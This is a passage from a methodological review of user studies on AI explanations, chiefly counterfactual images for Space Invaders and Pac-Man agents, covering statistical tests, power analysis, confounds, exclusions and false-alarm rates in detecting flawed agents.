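Nobody identified the flaw from the videos alone, so nobody could get worse at this harder task, and the totals are enough to calculate McNemar's test. In the CSE group, 18 people improved, which gives p = 0.000008. In the nearest-neighbour group, five improved, which again gives an exact p-value of 0.0625 and a mid-p value of 0.031. Whether that improvement is significant therefore depends on the version of the test. The paper's p-value is 0.014, which matches a chi-square test of five correct answers against none.

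However, comparing five correct answers with zero can make guesses look like insight. At the chance level of 12.5%, the probability that *k* of 30 people are right is

P(k) = C(30, k) × 0.125ᵏ × 0.875³⁰⁻ᵏ

Adding this up for five or more correct diagnoses gives a probability of about 32%, so five is unremarkable by this standard. The probability of 18 or more is about one in a billion.

Participants who had chosen the right agent would name the ship a quarter of the time if they were guessing. In the nearest-neighbour group, 5 of 14 named it, and guessing would produce at least that many about 26% of the time. In the CSE group, 18 of 27 named it. The CSE images therefore helped people work out what was wrong, as well as pick the right agent.

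But the answers given before the explanations cast doubt on the figure of 12.5%. If all 60 participants had guessed evenly among the agents and objects, the chance that none would be right would have been 0.875⁶⁰, or about one in 3,000. A few people answered "can't tell" about the agent, which raises that chance only slightly. This supports the idea that participants had ruled out the ship.

None of the 60 answers given before the explanations was correct, which would be unlikely if the true rate of lucky answers were above about 5%. The rate was therefore well below 12.5%. At a rate of 5%, five or more correct answers out of 30 would occur less than 2% of the time, so the nearest-neighbour images appear to have helped a few people after all.

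This argument depends on people guessing in the same way both times. After ten minutes of confusing pictures, someone might stop ruling out the ship without having learned anything about it, and would then spread their guesses more evenly. The five correct answers could therefore reflect either understanding or a change in how people guessed. In the existing data, participants' written reflections would be the best evidence of which it was, because someone who understood the flaw could mention that the ship never seemed to matter.

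### Comparing the two groups directly

Researchers who want to claim that one effect is larger than another have to test the difference between the effects. A significant improvement with CSE and a non-significant change in the other group are therefore not enough to show that CSE works better. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, call this reasoning very common but incorrect. They show two simulated groups of 20 with almost the same relationship between two measurements, where the relationship is significant in only one group. A small difference in the data can move one result across the 5% threshold.

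The two groups consist of different people, so Fisher's exact test is suitable for comparing the 27 correct choices in one with the 14 in the other, and McNemar's test is not. Fisher's test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the 41 correct answers at least this unevenly between two groups of 30, which is about 0.0006. The difference is 43 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20 to 61. CSE was clearly better in this experiment, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

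For naming the flaw, 18 against 5 gives a p-value of about 0.001.

The nearest-neighbour group had a slight lead before the explanations, so comparing final answers if anything understates the advantage of CSE. Another comparison scores each person +1 for improving, −1 for getting worse and 0 for no change. The average is +0.33 in the CSE group and −0.17 in the nearest-neighbour group, a difference of 0.50. The uncertainty is greatest if as many people changed as the totals allow, which is 16 in the CSE group and 27 in the nearest-neighbour group. Even then, the standard error is about 0.21 and the p-value about 0.02, so the advantage of CSE holds however the individual answers changed.

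### How many participants a study needs

The experiment could detect the improvement with CSE because it was so large. For two separate groups of equal size with expected success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of a significant result is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. To tell 57% from 90%, the rates before and after CSE, a study needs about 27 people per group. To tell 57% from 70%, it needs about 214. An explanation that raised success to 70% could still be worth having in an acceptance test, but a study with 30 people per group would usually miss it.

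Testing the same people twice can reduce the number of participants needed, depending on how many change their answer. If 20% change, detecting a rise from 57% to 70% takes about 90 people in total. If a third change, it takes about 150, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel each other out. Publishing how each person's answer changed could also help other researchers plan their studies.

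It would be risky to choose a new study's sample size based on the rise from 57% to 90%. Makin and Orban de Xivry warn that small studies tend to overestimate effects, because only a large difference can reach significance in a small sample. If researchers mainly publish and follow up significant results, they will plan new studies with estimates that are too optimistic. It is safer to decide what improvement would be worth detecting and calculate the sample size from that.

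Few user studies of explanations report a power analysis, the calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies. Of the 126 purely quantitative papers, 111 reported no power analysis. In 194 of the 220 papers, they found no reason for the sample size, even though they counted a rule of thumb or a limited budget as a reason. Nevertheless, 150 of the 220 drew at least one conclusion about users or people in general.

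*Explanation Navigator* (2026), a more recent example of such planning, describes an online study of a chat tool that guides people through AI explanations. Before recruiting, the researchers calculated that they needed about 53 people in each of six conditions, or 318 in total. They recruited 320 and kept 316 after attention checks. Their calculation assumed a "medium" effect, which is a statistical convention. Researchers planning a detection study can do better by basing the calculation on the improvement a customer would care about.

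### Agents and images are samples too

All these calculations treat the 60 participants as a sample of the people who might use the explanations. But Olson and colleagues also want to draw conclusions about agents and images the participants never saw. Testing more people would show more precisely how well people do with the experiment's two agents, but not whether the result holds for other agents or images.

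A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 75% of people find the flawed agent on average, but that the rate varies between pairs of agents with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The standard error of a study's estimate of that average is then

- about 17 points with 30 people and one pair of agents
- about 15 points with 300 people and one pair
- about 10 points with 30 people divided among five pairs.

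With a single pair, adding participants cannot bring the error below 15 points. Thirty people divided among five pairs give a better estimate than 300 people who all judge the same pair. Training more agents may therefore be a better use of money than recruiting more people.

Psychologists face the same problem with words and pictures. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a 2025 tutorial, describes the items participants see as a random sample of those the researchers could have used. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* calls it the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy when researchers treat the chosen items as if no others existed but still draw conclusions about items in general.

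A *mixed-effects model* can take people, agents and images into account together. For right-or-wrong answers, it can be written as

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x + u + v + w

where *P* is the probability of a correct answer and *x* is 1 with an explanation and 0 without. The numbers *u*, *v* and *w* shift the odds up or down for a particular person, agent and image. The model estimates how much these shifts vary and takes that into account when it estimates β₁, the effect of the explanation. Some researchers instead analyse the results once by person and once by item. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* warns that this still produces too many false alarms.

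Olson and colleagues could not have fitted this model to the answers they collected. They used only one pair of agents, so they could not estimate how much agents differ, and each participant gave one overall judgement after seeing all the images. A new study could give different participants different agents and different sets of images, and ask for a judgement after each set.

As with judgements of realism, several answers from one person do not count as answers from several people. In an example from Makin and Orban de Xivry, researchers measure ten people before and after a treatment. A correlation has to reach 0.63 to be significant with ten data points, but only 0.44 if the researchers wrongly treat the 20 measurements as independent.

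Explanations can also affect people differently. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested whether text from a language model helps people understand charts that explain an AI system. Each participant gave 14 ratings on a five-point scale for each outcome. The text raised ratings of understanding by roughly 0.4 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.49 between participants. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one person in five would have felt that they understood less with the text. The researchers checked their result by repeatedly drawing participants at random from the data. They kept each person's 14 ratings together because those ratings are not independent.

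The right unit of analysis depends on the question. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compares computed quality scores with people's ratings of the same explanations, so its power analysis counts explanations. Each dataset had only 25 or 30, enough to detect a correlation of 0.5 or more. More raters would have made each explanation's average rating more precise but would not have increased the sample size.

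### Deciding on the analysis in advance

The answers of the nearest-neighbour group can yield a p-value anywhere from 0.001 to 0.44, depending on the test and on details the paper leaves out. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data may pick the one that gives the result they want, even without meaning to. There is no sign that Olson and colleagues did this, and their main result does not depend on such a choice. But readers cannot rule it out for a study whose result is less clear.

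*Preregistration* addresses this problem. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. For a detection study, the plan should state whether "can't tell" counts as wrong, whether the main outcome is choosing the agent or naming the flaw, and which comparison decides the result. If researchers test two outcomes in two groups at the usual 5% threshold, and the four tests are independent, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will show an effect when none exists. They can reduce this risk by naming one main test or by setting a stricter threshold for each.

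The plan should also say which participants the researchers will exclude. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, nine people admitted to answering at random or looking things up elsewhere. The researchers report that the effect remained significant without these nine, so readers can see that the conclusion does not depend on whether they are included.

Researchers who preregister a study can still explore their data, as long as they label the results as exploratory. Makin and Orban de Xivry also point out that a team can preregister a repeat of its own experiment once it knows the first results. A preregistered repeat of the Space Invaders study could use several new pairs of agents and compare CSE directly with nearest-neighbour counterfactuals as its main test.

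## Ruling out other causes of an apparent benefit

After participants saw CSE images, the share who picked the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%. So large a change is unlikely to be due to chance, but a statistical test can't show what caused it. Between their first and second answers, participants went through a tutorial, spent at least ten minutes on 20 explanations and saw a chart of their own judgements. Any of these might have helped them, regardless of what the images showed.

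### Practice, effort and instructions

Participants always saw the explanations after they had already answered once, so they might have done better the second time simply because they had longer to think. They could not have gained from watching the agents again, because Olson and colleagues did not let them return to the videos. The nearest-neighbour group is the best evidence against the other effects of practice. It had the same task order, query states and minimum viewing time, and a chart of its own, but its success rate fell from 63% to 47%.

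This comparison would be conclusive only if the nearest-neighbour images did no harm. If a second attempt alone raised success by 10 percentage points, the CSE images would have added 23 points and the nearest-neighbour images would have lowered success by 27. For practice to explain the whole 33-point rise, the nearest-neighbour images would have had to lower success by 50 points. That seems unlikely, but practice could still account for part of the gain.

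A *placebo explanation*, which takes as much effort to study as a real one but carries no useful information, would separate the two effects. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment where people studied five decisions of an image classifier and then predicted its decisions on seven new images. Some received uninformative explanations, to test whether explanations help merely by making people more engaged. These participants became worse at predicting the classifier. Extra engagement was therefore not enough to help them, and poor explanations can do harm, as the nearest-neighbour images may have done. A study needs a no-explanation group as well as a placebo group, because a method could beat a harmful placebo without helping people.

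The instructions also suited CSE better than nearest-neighbour retrieval. The tutorial described the second picture as the smallest change that would make the agent act differently. CSE is at least designed to produce such a change, but a retrieved image can differ from the query state in many ways that have nothing to do with the agent's choice. People in the nearest-neighbour group who followed the instructions would have mistaken these irrelevant differences for reasons.

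The tutorial may have hinted at the flaw. The facilitator showed participants a Space Invaders example in which the ship had moved and a barrier had been repaired, and left it on the projector during the task. Someone who has just seen that the ship can move is more likely to notice when it never does. The paper prints only one script, so both groups probably got this hint, but it was useful only with the CSE images. A customer without the hint might find the flaw less often.

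A facilitator also led participants through the study at the same pace. If everyone in a session saw the same kind of explanation, a helpful question from one person could have improved the answers of several others. Olson and colleagues do not say how they assigned people to the two methods. Random assignment and a recorded tutorial would remove this doubt.

### Images, highlights and the chart

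Each explanation consisted of the query state, the counterfactual state and the highlights. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to, choosing from the aliens, the bullets, the ship and the barriers. They did not know which agent a picture came from. A chart shown only at the end gave how often they had ticked each object for "AI one" and for "AI two".

This arrangement prevented participants who already suspected one agent from interpreting its pictures to fit the suspicion. The pictures also could not have helped anyone choose an agent without the chart, because only the chart connected the pictures to the agents.

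The chart also combines the weak evidence from each picture. Suppose, as an invented example, that a participant ticks the ship for 40% of the normal agent's pictures and 10% of the flawed agent's, with each tick independent of the others. With one picture from each agent, the normal agent gets more ticks 36% of the time (0.4 × 0.9). With ten from each, it gets more ticks about 92% of the time. One participant with CSE images wrote that the chart had influenced the decision most. Another, in the nearest-neighbour group, had suspected that the flawed agent could not see the barriers but dropped the idea after seeing the chart.

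The nearest-neighbour group also had a chart, so the chart alone does not explain the gain with CSE. The effects of the images and the highlights are harder to separate. After each of the 20 explanations, participants reported which part they had relied on, and the most common answer with CSE was "mostly highlights" (204 of 600 responses). Someone could perhaps have solved the task from the highlights alone, by checking whether the ship was ever blue. Olson and colleagues suggest that highlights alone might be informative enough in other visual settings.

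Participants' opinions can't show which part of the explanation helped. All 60 said the explanations were useful, including those in the nearest-neighbour group, which became less accurate. To find out, researchers would have to give separate groups the images alone, the highlights alone and both together.

### Different settings for the two agents and methods

The flawed agent's generator used a λ of 100 instead of the 50 used for most agents, which made the changes in its pictures larger. The aliens and barriers in them may therefore have changed more obviously around a ship that stayed still.

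The higher λ probably did not cause the ship to stay still, because raising λ normally makes more things change, and Huber and colleagues found the same pattern with GANterfactual-RL, which does not use this λ. But the higher λ may have made the pattern easier to see, and the researchers chose it knowing which agent was flawed. To rule this out, they could generate images for both agents at both settings, or have someone who does not know which agent is flawed choose λ for each.

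The rules for choosing the counterfactual action can't explain why people did better with CSE than with the videos alone, since CSE used the same rule for both agents. They could explain part of its advantage over nearest-neighbour images. In the researchers' examples for the flawed agent, the CSE image changes the action from "move left and shoot" to "move right", the action that needed the largest change. The nearest-neighbour image changes it only to "move left", the closest match. The CSE example is therefore about why the ship moves left rather than right, while the nearest-neighbour example is only about whether it shoots.

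Olson and colleagues chose these rules to get the best pictures from each method. This choice is fair for comparing two complete methods, but it doesn't show whether generated images are better than real ones when both explain the same action. A further comparison could use the same counterfactual action for both.

The flawed agent also trained for about three times as long as the normal one. If long training makes an agent's choices depend less on the ship's exact position, the ship might stay still in the flawed agent's CSE images even if that agent could see it. Huber and colleagues used the same two agents, so their results do not rule this out. The simplest check is to train a normal agent for 160 million steps and make CSE images for it. If the ship moves in some of them, long training is not the cause.

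### How pictures can help without changing the action

A harder problem is the low validity of CSE images, fewer than one in five of which made the agent take the intended action in the test by Huber and colleagues. If an image is supposed to show when an agent would move right, but the agent does not move right when given that image, it is not obvious why anyone would learn from it.

Huber and colleagues answer that participants only had to see what changes from picture to picture, not how it must change before the agent acts differently. The flawed agent's ship never changes, which reveals the flaw even if the agent would not really have moved right in any of the pictures.

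This account fits the results well. Two-thirds of the people who picked the flawed agent with CSE also named the ship, so most of them had learned something about the flaw itself. The nearest-neighbour images, in which the flawed agent's ship often moved, helped much less.

Another possible explanation is that some of the invalid pictures were partly right about what had to change. Validity counts only complete successes. If a picture raises the probability of "move right" from 0.05 to 0.35 while "move left" remains at 0.40, it counts as a failure, although it correctly shows what makes moving right more likely. Huber and colleagues tested validity on newly generated images, so the validity of the 20 explanations that participants saw is unknown.

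Researchers could test both explanations by feeding those 20 pictures to the agents and recording all six probabilities. They already have 600 sets of ticks from the CSE group to compare with the results. If Huber and colleagues are right, participants should have ticked the ship when it changed in a picture, whether or not the picture altered the agent's action. If partial validity mattered, participants' ticks should be more accurate for pictures that moved the probabilities in the intended direction.

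A stronger test would use pictures made without the agent. Experimenters could edit game screens at random but always leave the ship unchanged, then present the results as explanations of a sound agent. If people concluded that this agent can't see its ship, the unchanged ship would be enough to persuade them, whether or not the agent has the flaw. The test would also show how easily a faulty generator could make people distrust a sound agent.

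For other kinds of flaw, knowing which objects change may not be enough. Suppose that one Pac-Man agent flees from ghosts and another chases them when it should not. The ghosts should change in both agents' pictures, because both agents respond to them. To tell the agents apart, a viewer has to know whether an agent turns away when a ghost comes closer or when it moves off. If only one picture in five has the effect it is supposed to have, someone who takes the pictures literally will usually be wrong. Similarly, pictures for a careful car and for one that brakes too late would both show the vehicle in front changing position, and only the distance at which the car starts to brake would reveal the fault.

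CSE might also miss some flaws in what an agent looks at, such as a Pong agent tracking the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The paddle follows the ball, so the positions of both predict the agent's action. CSE would probably redraw both, and a viewer would conclude that the agent watches the ball. To reveal the fault, someone has to move the ball, leave the paddle where it is and check what the agent does. The resulting image has to be tested on the agent because the generator only learns which things occurred together in recorded play.

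A sound agent could look flawed for a similar reason. If an agent can see the barriers but seldom needs to take them into account, the barriers will seldom change in its pictures. A viewer who has learned to assume that an agent cannot see objects that stay unchanged would wrongly report that this agent cannot see the barriers.

Huber and colleagues' own Pac-Man study suggests that pictures with low validity can help people detect more than an agent's blindness. Participants had to name the object that mattered most to each of three agents, all of which could see everything. They averaged 0.80 out of 3 without explanations, 1.18 with CSE and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The researchers had expected CSE to mislead people. But participants again had to say only which object mattered, not how it mattered, so the results do not show that people could tell chasing from fleeing.

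### Whether explanations reveal defective image classifiers

Research on image classifiers is less encouraging. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells programs that recognise animals. Participants saw photographs of dogs, the breed the program had named, and a map of the parts of the image that had most influenced its answer. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend selling the program.

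One program relied on the background of the photograph instead of the dog. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they had expected, but they did not firmly reject the program. Its median ratings were 2, 2 and 3 with three kinds of map, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for the unflawed program. Participants much more firmly rejected a program trained on wrongly labelled pictures, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, mainly because it named the wrong breeds, which they could see without a map.

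The Space Invaders participants had no such visible errors to rely on, since both agents played well. But their decision was also easier, because they only had to say which of two agents was worse, whereas the dog-breed testers had to decide whether a single program was good enough. Someone who finds a map odd but thinks it may be normal may give a flawed program a middling rating on its own and still choose correctly when a sound one is next to it.

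Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much it helps to know what to look for. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They warned one of two groups that the program might rely on a *spurious signal*, something in the picture that tends to occur with the right answer but has no real connection to it. The table gives the median recommendations on the same five-point scale. The TCAV method measures how much a program relies on a concept chosen by the user, such as a striped pattern.

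| What participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Importance maps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the rating of the defective program from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so participants became more doubtful but did not reject it. They rejected it only when they had both the warning and the concept scores.

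People who saw influential training examples gave the sound program a median rating of 3, the same as the defective one, so these explanations seem to have made them suspicious of both. The warning alone also lowered the sound program's median rating from 4 to 3 when people saw only its predictions. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but they suggest that both explanations and warnings can make people distrust a sound program.

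Olson and colleagues gave participants an even more specific warning: one agent had a sensor malfunction, and there were four listed objects it might not see. The study's 90% success rate therefore applies to people who know that there is a fault, what kind it is and which objects to consider, none of which a customer would normally know.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with the 2022 user study, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals. It proposes a score for how well an explanation method separates models that rely on such a signal from models that do not. The score can show that the information is present in the explanations, but people may still fail to notice or use it. There does not appear to be a published repeat of the user study. That study tested classifiers and other kinds of explanation, so its results do not show that counterfactual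 states would fail in the same way.

### False alarms

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes four ways earlier studies tested explanations. In one, people examine a single model with a known bug and say whether they would trust it. In another, they compare two models that perform about equally well, only one of which has the bug, and choose the one they prefer. Olson and colleagues also had people compare two models. This is a good way to measure whether people can tell two agents apart, but it doesn't include a case where neither agent is flawed.

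After seeing CSE images, two of the 30 participants picked the normal agent as the flawed one, and one could not tell. Participants knew that exactly one agent was flawed, so evidence against one agent counted in favour of the other. Someone examining a normal agent alone would not have this comparison, so the result does not mean that the false alarm rate was 2 in 30.

The d′ measure used for judgements of realism gives a rough estimate of the difference. If 90% of people choose correctly between two agents, d′ is √2 × 1.28, or about 1.81. People with the same d′ who judged one agent at a time, without favouring either answer, would detect about 82% of the flawed agents and wrongly call about 18% of the sound ones flawed. If they were cautious enough to call only 10% of the sound agents flawed, they would detect about 70% of the flawed ones. This assumes that people use the evidence equally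 well in both tasks, which the experiment did not test.

False alarms matter most when flawed agents are rare. Suppose that 5% of agents are flawed and that people detect 90% of these but also accuse 10% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 agents, they would correctly accuse 45 of the 50 flawed agents and wrongly accuse 95 of the 950 sound ones. The share of accusations that are right is

45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 0.32

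So about two in three accusations would be wrong, even though both rates sound good. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 4.7% for half of the accusations to be right. A verdict that an agent is sound would be far more reliable, since only 5 of the 860 agents that passed would be flawed. The explanations could still help a customer decide which agents to inspect more closely, but the customer should not reject an agent on this evidence alone.

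Explanations can themselves make a sound model look suspicious, before anyone interprets them. Adebayo and colleagues compared importance maps from two programs that estimate bone age from hand X-rays, a sound one and one that relied on a hospital tag in the image. On X-rays with the tag, the two programs' maps had a similarity of 0.51 to 0.68 on an index where 1 means identical, which the researchers consider moderate. The sound program's maps often highlighted the tag even though the program did not use it.

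### A better experiment

A new study could separate most of these causes by randomly assigning people to groups that see different material. Separate groups are better than giving everyone both conditions in a balanced order, because someone who has learned from CSE images that an agent can't see its ship will still know this when judging the next agent from a video alone.

| Group | What participants see after the videos | What the group helps to measure |
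|---|---|---|
| 1 | The videos again, for as long as the other groups spend on explanations | The effect of extra time |
| 2 | CSE images, highlights and a chart, with pictures assigned to the agents at random | The effect of effort, instructions and the chart |
| 3 | Highlights only | The effect of the highlights |
| 4 | CSE images only | The effect of the images |
| 5 | CSE images and highlights | The effect of combining them |
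| 6 | CSE images, highlights and a chart | The effect of adding the chart |

Group 2 receives the placebo. Its participants see the same pictures and do the same work as those in group 6, but half of the pictures counted for each agent in their chart come from the other agent, so the chart can't help them identify the flawed agent. Groups 3 to 5 have no chart, so each picture needs a label naming its agent. Groups 2 and 6 should see labels too, so that the chart's effect can be measured separately from that of the labels. Group 2's labels should follow the same random assignment as its chart.

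If 70% succeed with the placebo and 90% with the full explanation, the study needs about 62 people in each group for an 80% chance of a significant difference. Six groups of that size would need 372 people. A seventh group could see nearest-neighbour images, with the same counterfactual actions as CSE and instructions that do not describe the differences as minimal.

Some participants should receive two sound agents, and everyone should be able to answer that neither agent is flawed. The instructions should say that a fault may or may not be present, without naming its type. Researchers need many judgements of sound pairs to measure the false-alarm rate well. Even if 30 people each examined one such pair and nobody reported a fault, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

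The study should also include agents with several different flaws. Besides an agent that can't see its ship, it could include one that pursues the wrong goal, one that reacts to the right object in the wrong way and one that relies on a misleading cue, as the Pong agents do. The study should have several agents of each type, along with sound agents trained for equally long. Adebayo and colleagues trained five models of each kind from different random starting points for their tests of classifiers.

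Finally, the researchers should feed every picture to the agent before the study and record how its action probabilities change. They could then compare valid and invalid pictures for each flaw. If Huber and colleagues are right, validity should make little difference for the agent that can't see its ship but a large difference for the agent that reacts to the right object in the wrong way.

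## Testing for more than a choice between two agents

In the Space Invaders study, participants only had to pick one of two agents and name what it could not see. A customer may also want to know what an agent is trying to achieve, how it will behave in unfamiliar surroundings, or what triggers an occasional fault. Several studies have tested participants on questions like these.

### Naming what matters to an agent

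Huber and colleagues tested whether people could tell what each of three Pac-Man agents was pursuing. One agent had been trained to earn the game's ordinary points, which are highest for eating blue ghosts. Another was rewarded only for power pills, and the third for survival. The researchers preregistered the study and recruited 90 people, 30 for each of three groups, through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

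For each agent, the control group saw five game images and the action the agent took in each. The other two groups also saw a counterfactual state for every image, made with CSE in one group and with GANterfactual-RL in the other. A slider blended the original image into the counterfactual one.

Participants then chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent. The list had six options: Pac-Man, ordinary pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. Participants earned a point if they chose the object that the agent's reward depended on and no wrong one. Choosing Pac-Man did not affect the score, because every agent relies on his position.

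| Group | People recruited | People analysed | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 | 30 | 0.80 |
| CSE | 30 | 28 | 1.18 |
| GANterfactual-RL | 30 | 23 | 1.65 |

Huber and colleagues do not give a chance level, but it can be calculated. There are 21 possible answers (six single objects and 15 pairs), and two of them earn the point. A participant who picked among all 21 at random would average 3 × 2/21, or about 0.29, and one who only picked single objects at random would average 0.5. The control group did better than both, so the five images and actions were informative by themselves.

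People who saw GANterfactual-RL images scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.001). A randomly chosen person who saw the images would outscore a randomly chosen person from the control group about 74% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

The advantage over CSE is less certain. The reported p-value of 0.038 comes from a one-tailed test, which covers only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which covers both directions, would give about 0.076.

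Huber and colleagues expected CSE images to mislead people, so they tested whether the control group scored higher than the CSE group. The p-value was 0.953, which means that if the images made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the control group would occur about 95% of the time. The scores clearly favoured the CSE group instead, and the researchers conclude that even CSE images improved understanding.

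Their one-tailed test cannot support the conclusion that the images help. Reversing its direction would give a p-value of about 0.05, but the direction of a one-tailed test must be chosen before seeing the data. A two-tailed test would give about 0.09. The result is still a good reason to test CSE again on this task.

### Unequal exclusions

Huber and colleagues excluded people who gave nonsensical written answers, finished much faster than average, or never looked at any of the counterfactual images while studying the agents. The last rule could not apply to the control group, which had no such images. They excluded nobody from the control group, two people from the CSE group and seven from the GANterfactual-RL group.

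The paper does not report how many people broke each rule. But nobody in the control group broke the rules that applied to everyone, so the rule about unopened images probably accounts for most of the nine exclusions.

Excluding people who ignored the counterfactual images makes the groups harder to compare, because those people were probably not trying very hard. The control group may have included equally careless people, but their scores stayed in the average. The people left in the GANterfactual-RL group may therefore have been more conscientious than the control group, and might have scored higher even without the images.

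A rough calculation suggests that the exclusions probably do not explain the whole benefit of GANterfactual-RL. The 23 people in that group earned about 38 points in total. If the seven excluded people had all scored zero, the average for the full group of 30 would have been 1.27, still well above the control group's 0.80. If they had averaged 0.80 themselves, it would have been 1.45. The advantage over CSE depends more on the exclusions. If everyone excluded from either group had scored zero, the averages would have been 1.27 for GANterfactual-RL and 1.10 for CSE, a difference of 0.17 instead of 0.47.

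Medical researchers avoid this problem with an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. This would also suit an acceptance test, because some customers will ignore the pictures too. Alternatively, experimenters could require the control group to click to open its plain game images and exclude anyone who never does.

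### From understanding an agent to choosing one

Huber and colleagues also tested whether people could use what they had learned about the agents. For each pair, participants said which agent should play for them if the goal was to earn more points, and which if the goal was to survive longer. They could look again at the images and their own descriptions. The researchers took the right answers from 50 games played by each agent.

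| Agent trained for | Average points | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary points | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Survival | 944 | 6,490 |

They left out one question because two of the agents survived for almost the same time. Each of the remaining five questions had two possible answers, so someone guessing would get 2.5 correct on average.

Neither kind of counterfactual image significantly improved these choices. For GANterfactual-RL, the one-tailed p-values were 0.852 against the control group and 0.876 against CSE. Values above 0.5 mean that the differences were in the opposite direction to the one predicted, so the results show no sign of a benefit that a larger study might have confirmed.

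Huber and colleagues suggest that people also needed to know the game well. The agent trained to survive lasts about nine times as long as the others but earns less than half as many points as the agent trained on ordinary points. The latter benefits from the high value of blue ghosts. Someone who correctly sees that an agent avoids ghosts may assume that it will collect more points in the long run, and so choose the wrong agent.

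A real customer would also hardly need an explanation for this task, since they could compare the agents' average scores and survival times. (The researchers had cropped the score and the remaining lives out of the images.) In a better test of an explanation, people would make a choice that they couldn't make from those figures, such as which agent will still play well after a change to the maze.

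Other kinds of explanation may suit questions about what an agent values. Huber and colleagues cite a study in which participants given reward decomposition, which separates the reward an agent expects into types, scored 60% of the maximum on a similar task. In another study, participants given importance maps scored 37%. The GANterfactual-RL group scored 1.65 out of 3, or 55%, but the experiments and participants differed, so the ranking is uncertain. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2024) showed people what would have happened after a different action. Combining this with reward decomposition significantly improved participants' understanding of agents' preferences.

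### Identifying the goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues asked participants which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. The researchers included the last goal to see whether people would recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player.

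They compared four kinds of explanation, none of them a counterfactual state:

- a video of the agent's play from a similar moment in its training
- a forecast, in words and a graph, of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps
- a sentence that describes the agent's next action
- an importance map.

All 100 participants saw all four kinds, in random order, and answered four questions about each.

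| Explanation | Correct answers | Participants with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|
| Video of similar play | 53.0% | 44 |
| Reward forecast | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 |
| Importance map | 22.5% | 5 |

With four goals to choose from, people who guessed would be right 25% of the time on average. About 5% of them would get at least three of four answers right, so only the video did much better than chance on this measure.

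Towers and colleagues did not include a condition without explanations, and they compare their results only with the 25% expected from guessing. This may be adequate for a sentence or an importance map, because the single game screen beside it probably reveals little about the agent. It is a bigger problem for the video, which shows the agent playing. Any clip of the agent might have worked equally well, even one not selected to match the current situation. Testing a group that saw randomly chosen clips would show how much the selection adds.

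The 34.9% for the reward forecast comes mostly from one goal. The agent that tries to lose a life receives −0.5 for every step it stays alive, while the other three agents receive only positive rewards. A participant who saw negative numbers in the forecast could therefore pick the right goal without understanding anything else, and 50.5% of answers for this goal were correct. The average for the other three goals works out at

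(4 × 34.9 − 50.5) / 3 ≈ 29.7%

so the forecast was of little help in telling them apart. A reward function that paid the same agent for dying instead of charging it for staying alive would have removed the clue.

Descriptions of the next action show a similar imbalance for a different reason. Participants were right about the survival goal 46.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 23% for the other three goals. But they chose survival in 144 of the 400 questions about these descriptions, when it was correct in only about 100. Someone who answers "survive" 36% of the time without looking at the explanation will be right in 36% of the questions about that goal, so a preference for one answer can be mistaken for knowledge, as it can when people judge whether an image is real.

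With importance maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People apparently had firm ideas about where on the screen an agent with a certain goal would look, and those places did not match the parts that influenced the network. Some goals were hard to tell apart even with the videos. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, slightly more people chose energy pills and ghosts (46) than the right answer (41).

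Towers and colleagues mention several weaknesses. Some participants found the task or explanations confusing, four questions per method gave little data, and the survey had comprehension questions at the start but no attention checks later. The agents sometimes pursued their own goals badly, which could mislead someone who correctly understood an explanation. The researchers also trained only one agent for each goal, so the differences between goals may partly be differences between those four agents.

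### Recognising the agent in a new place

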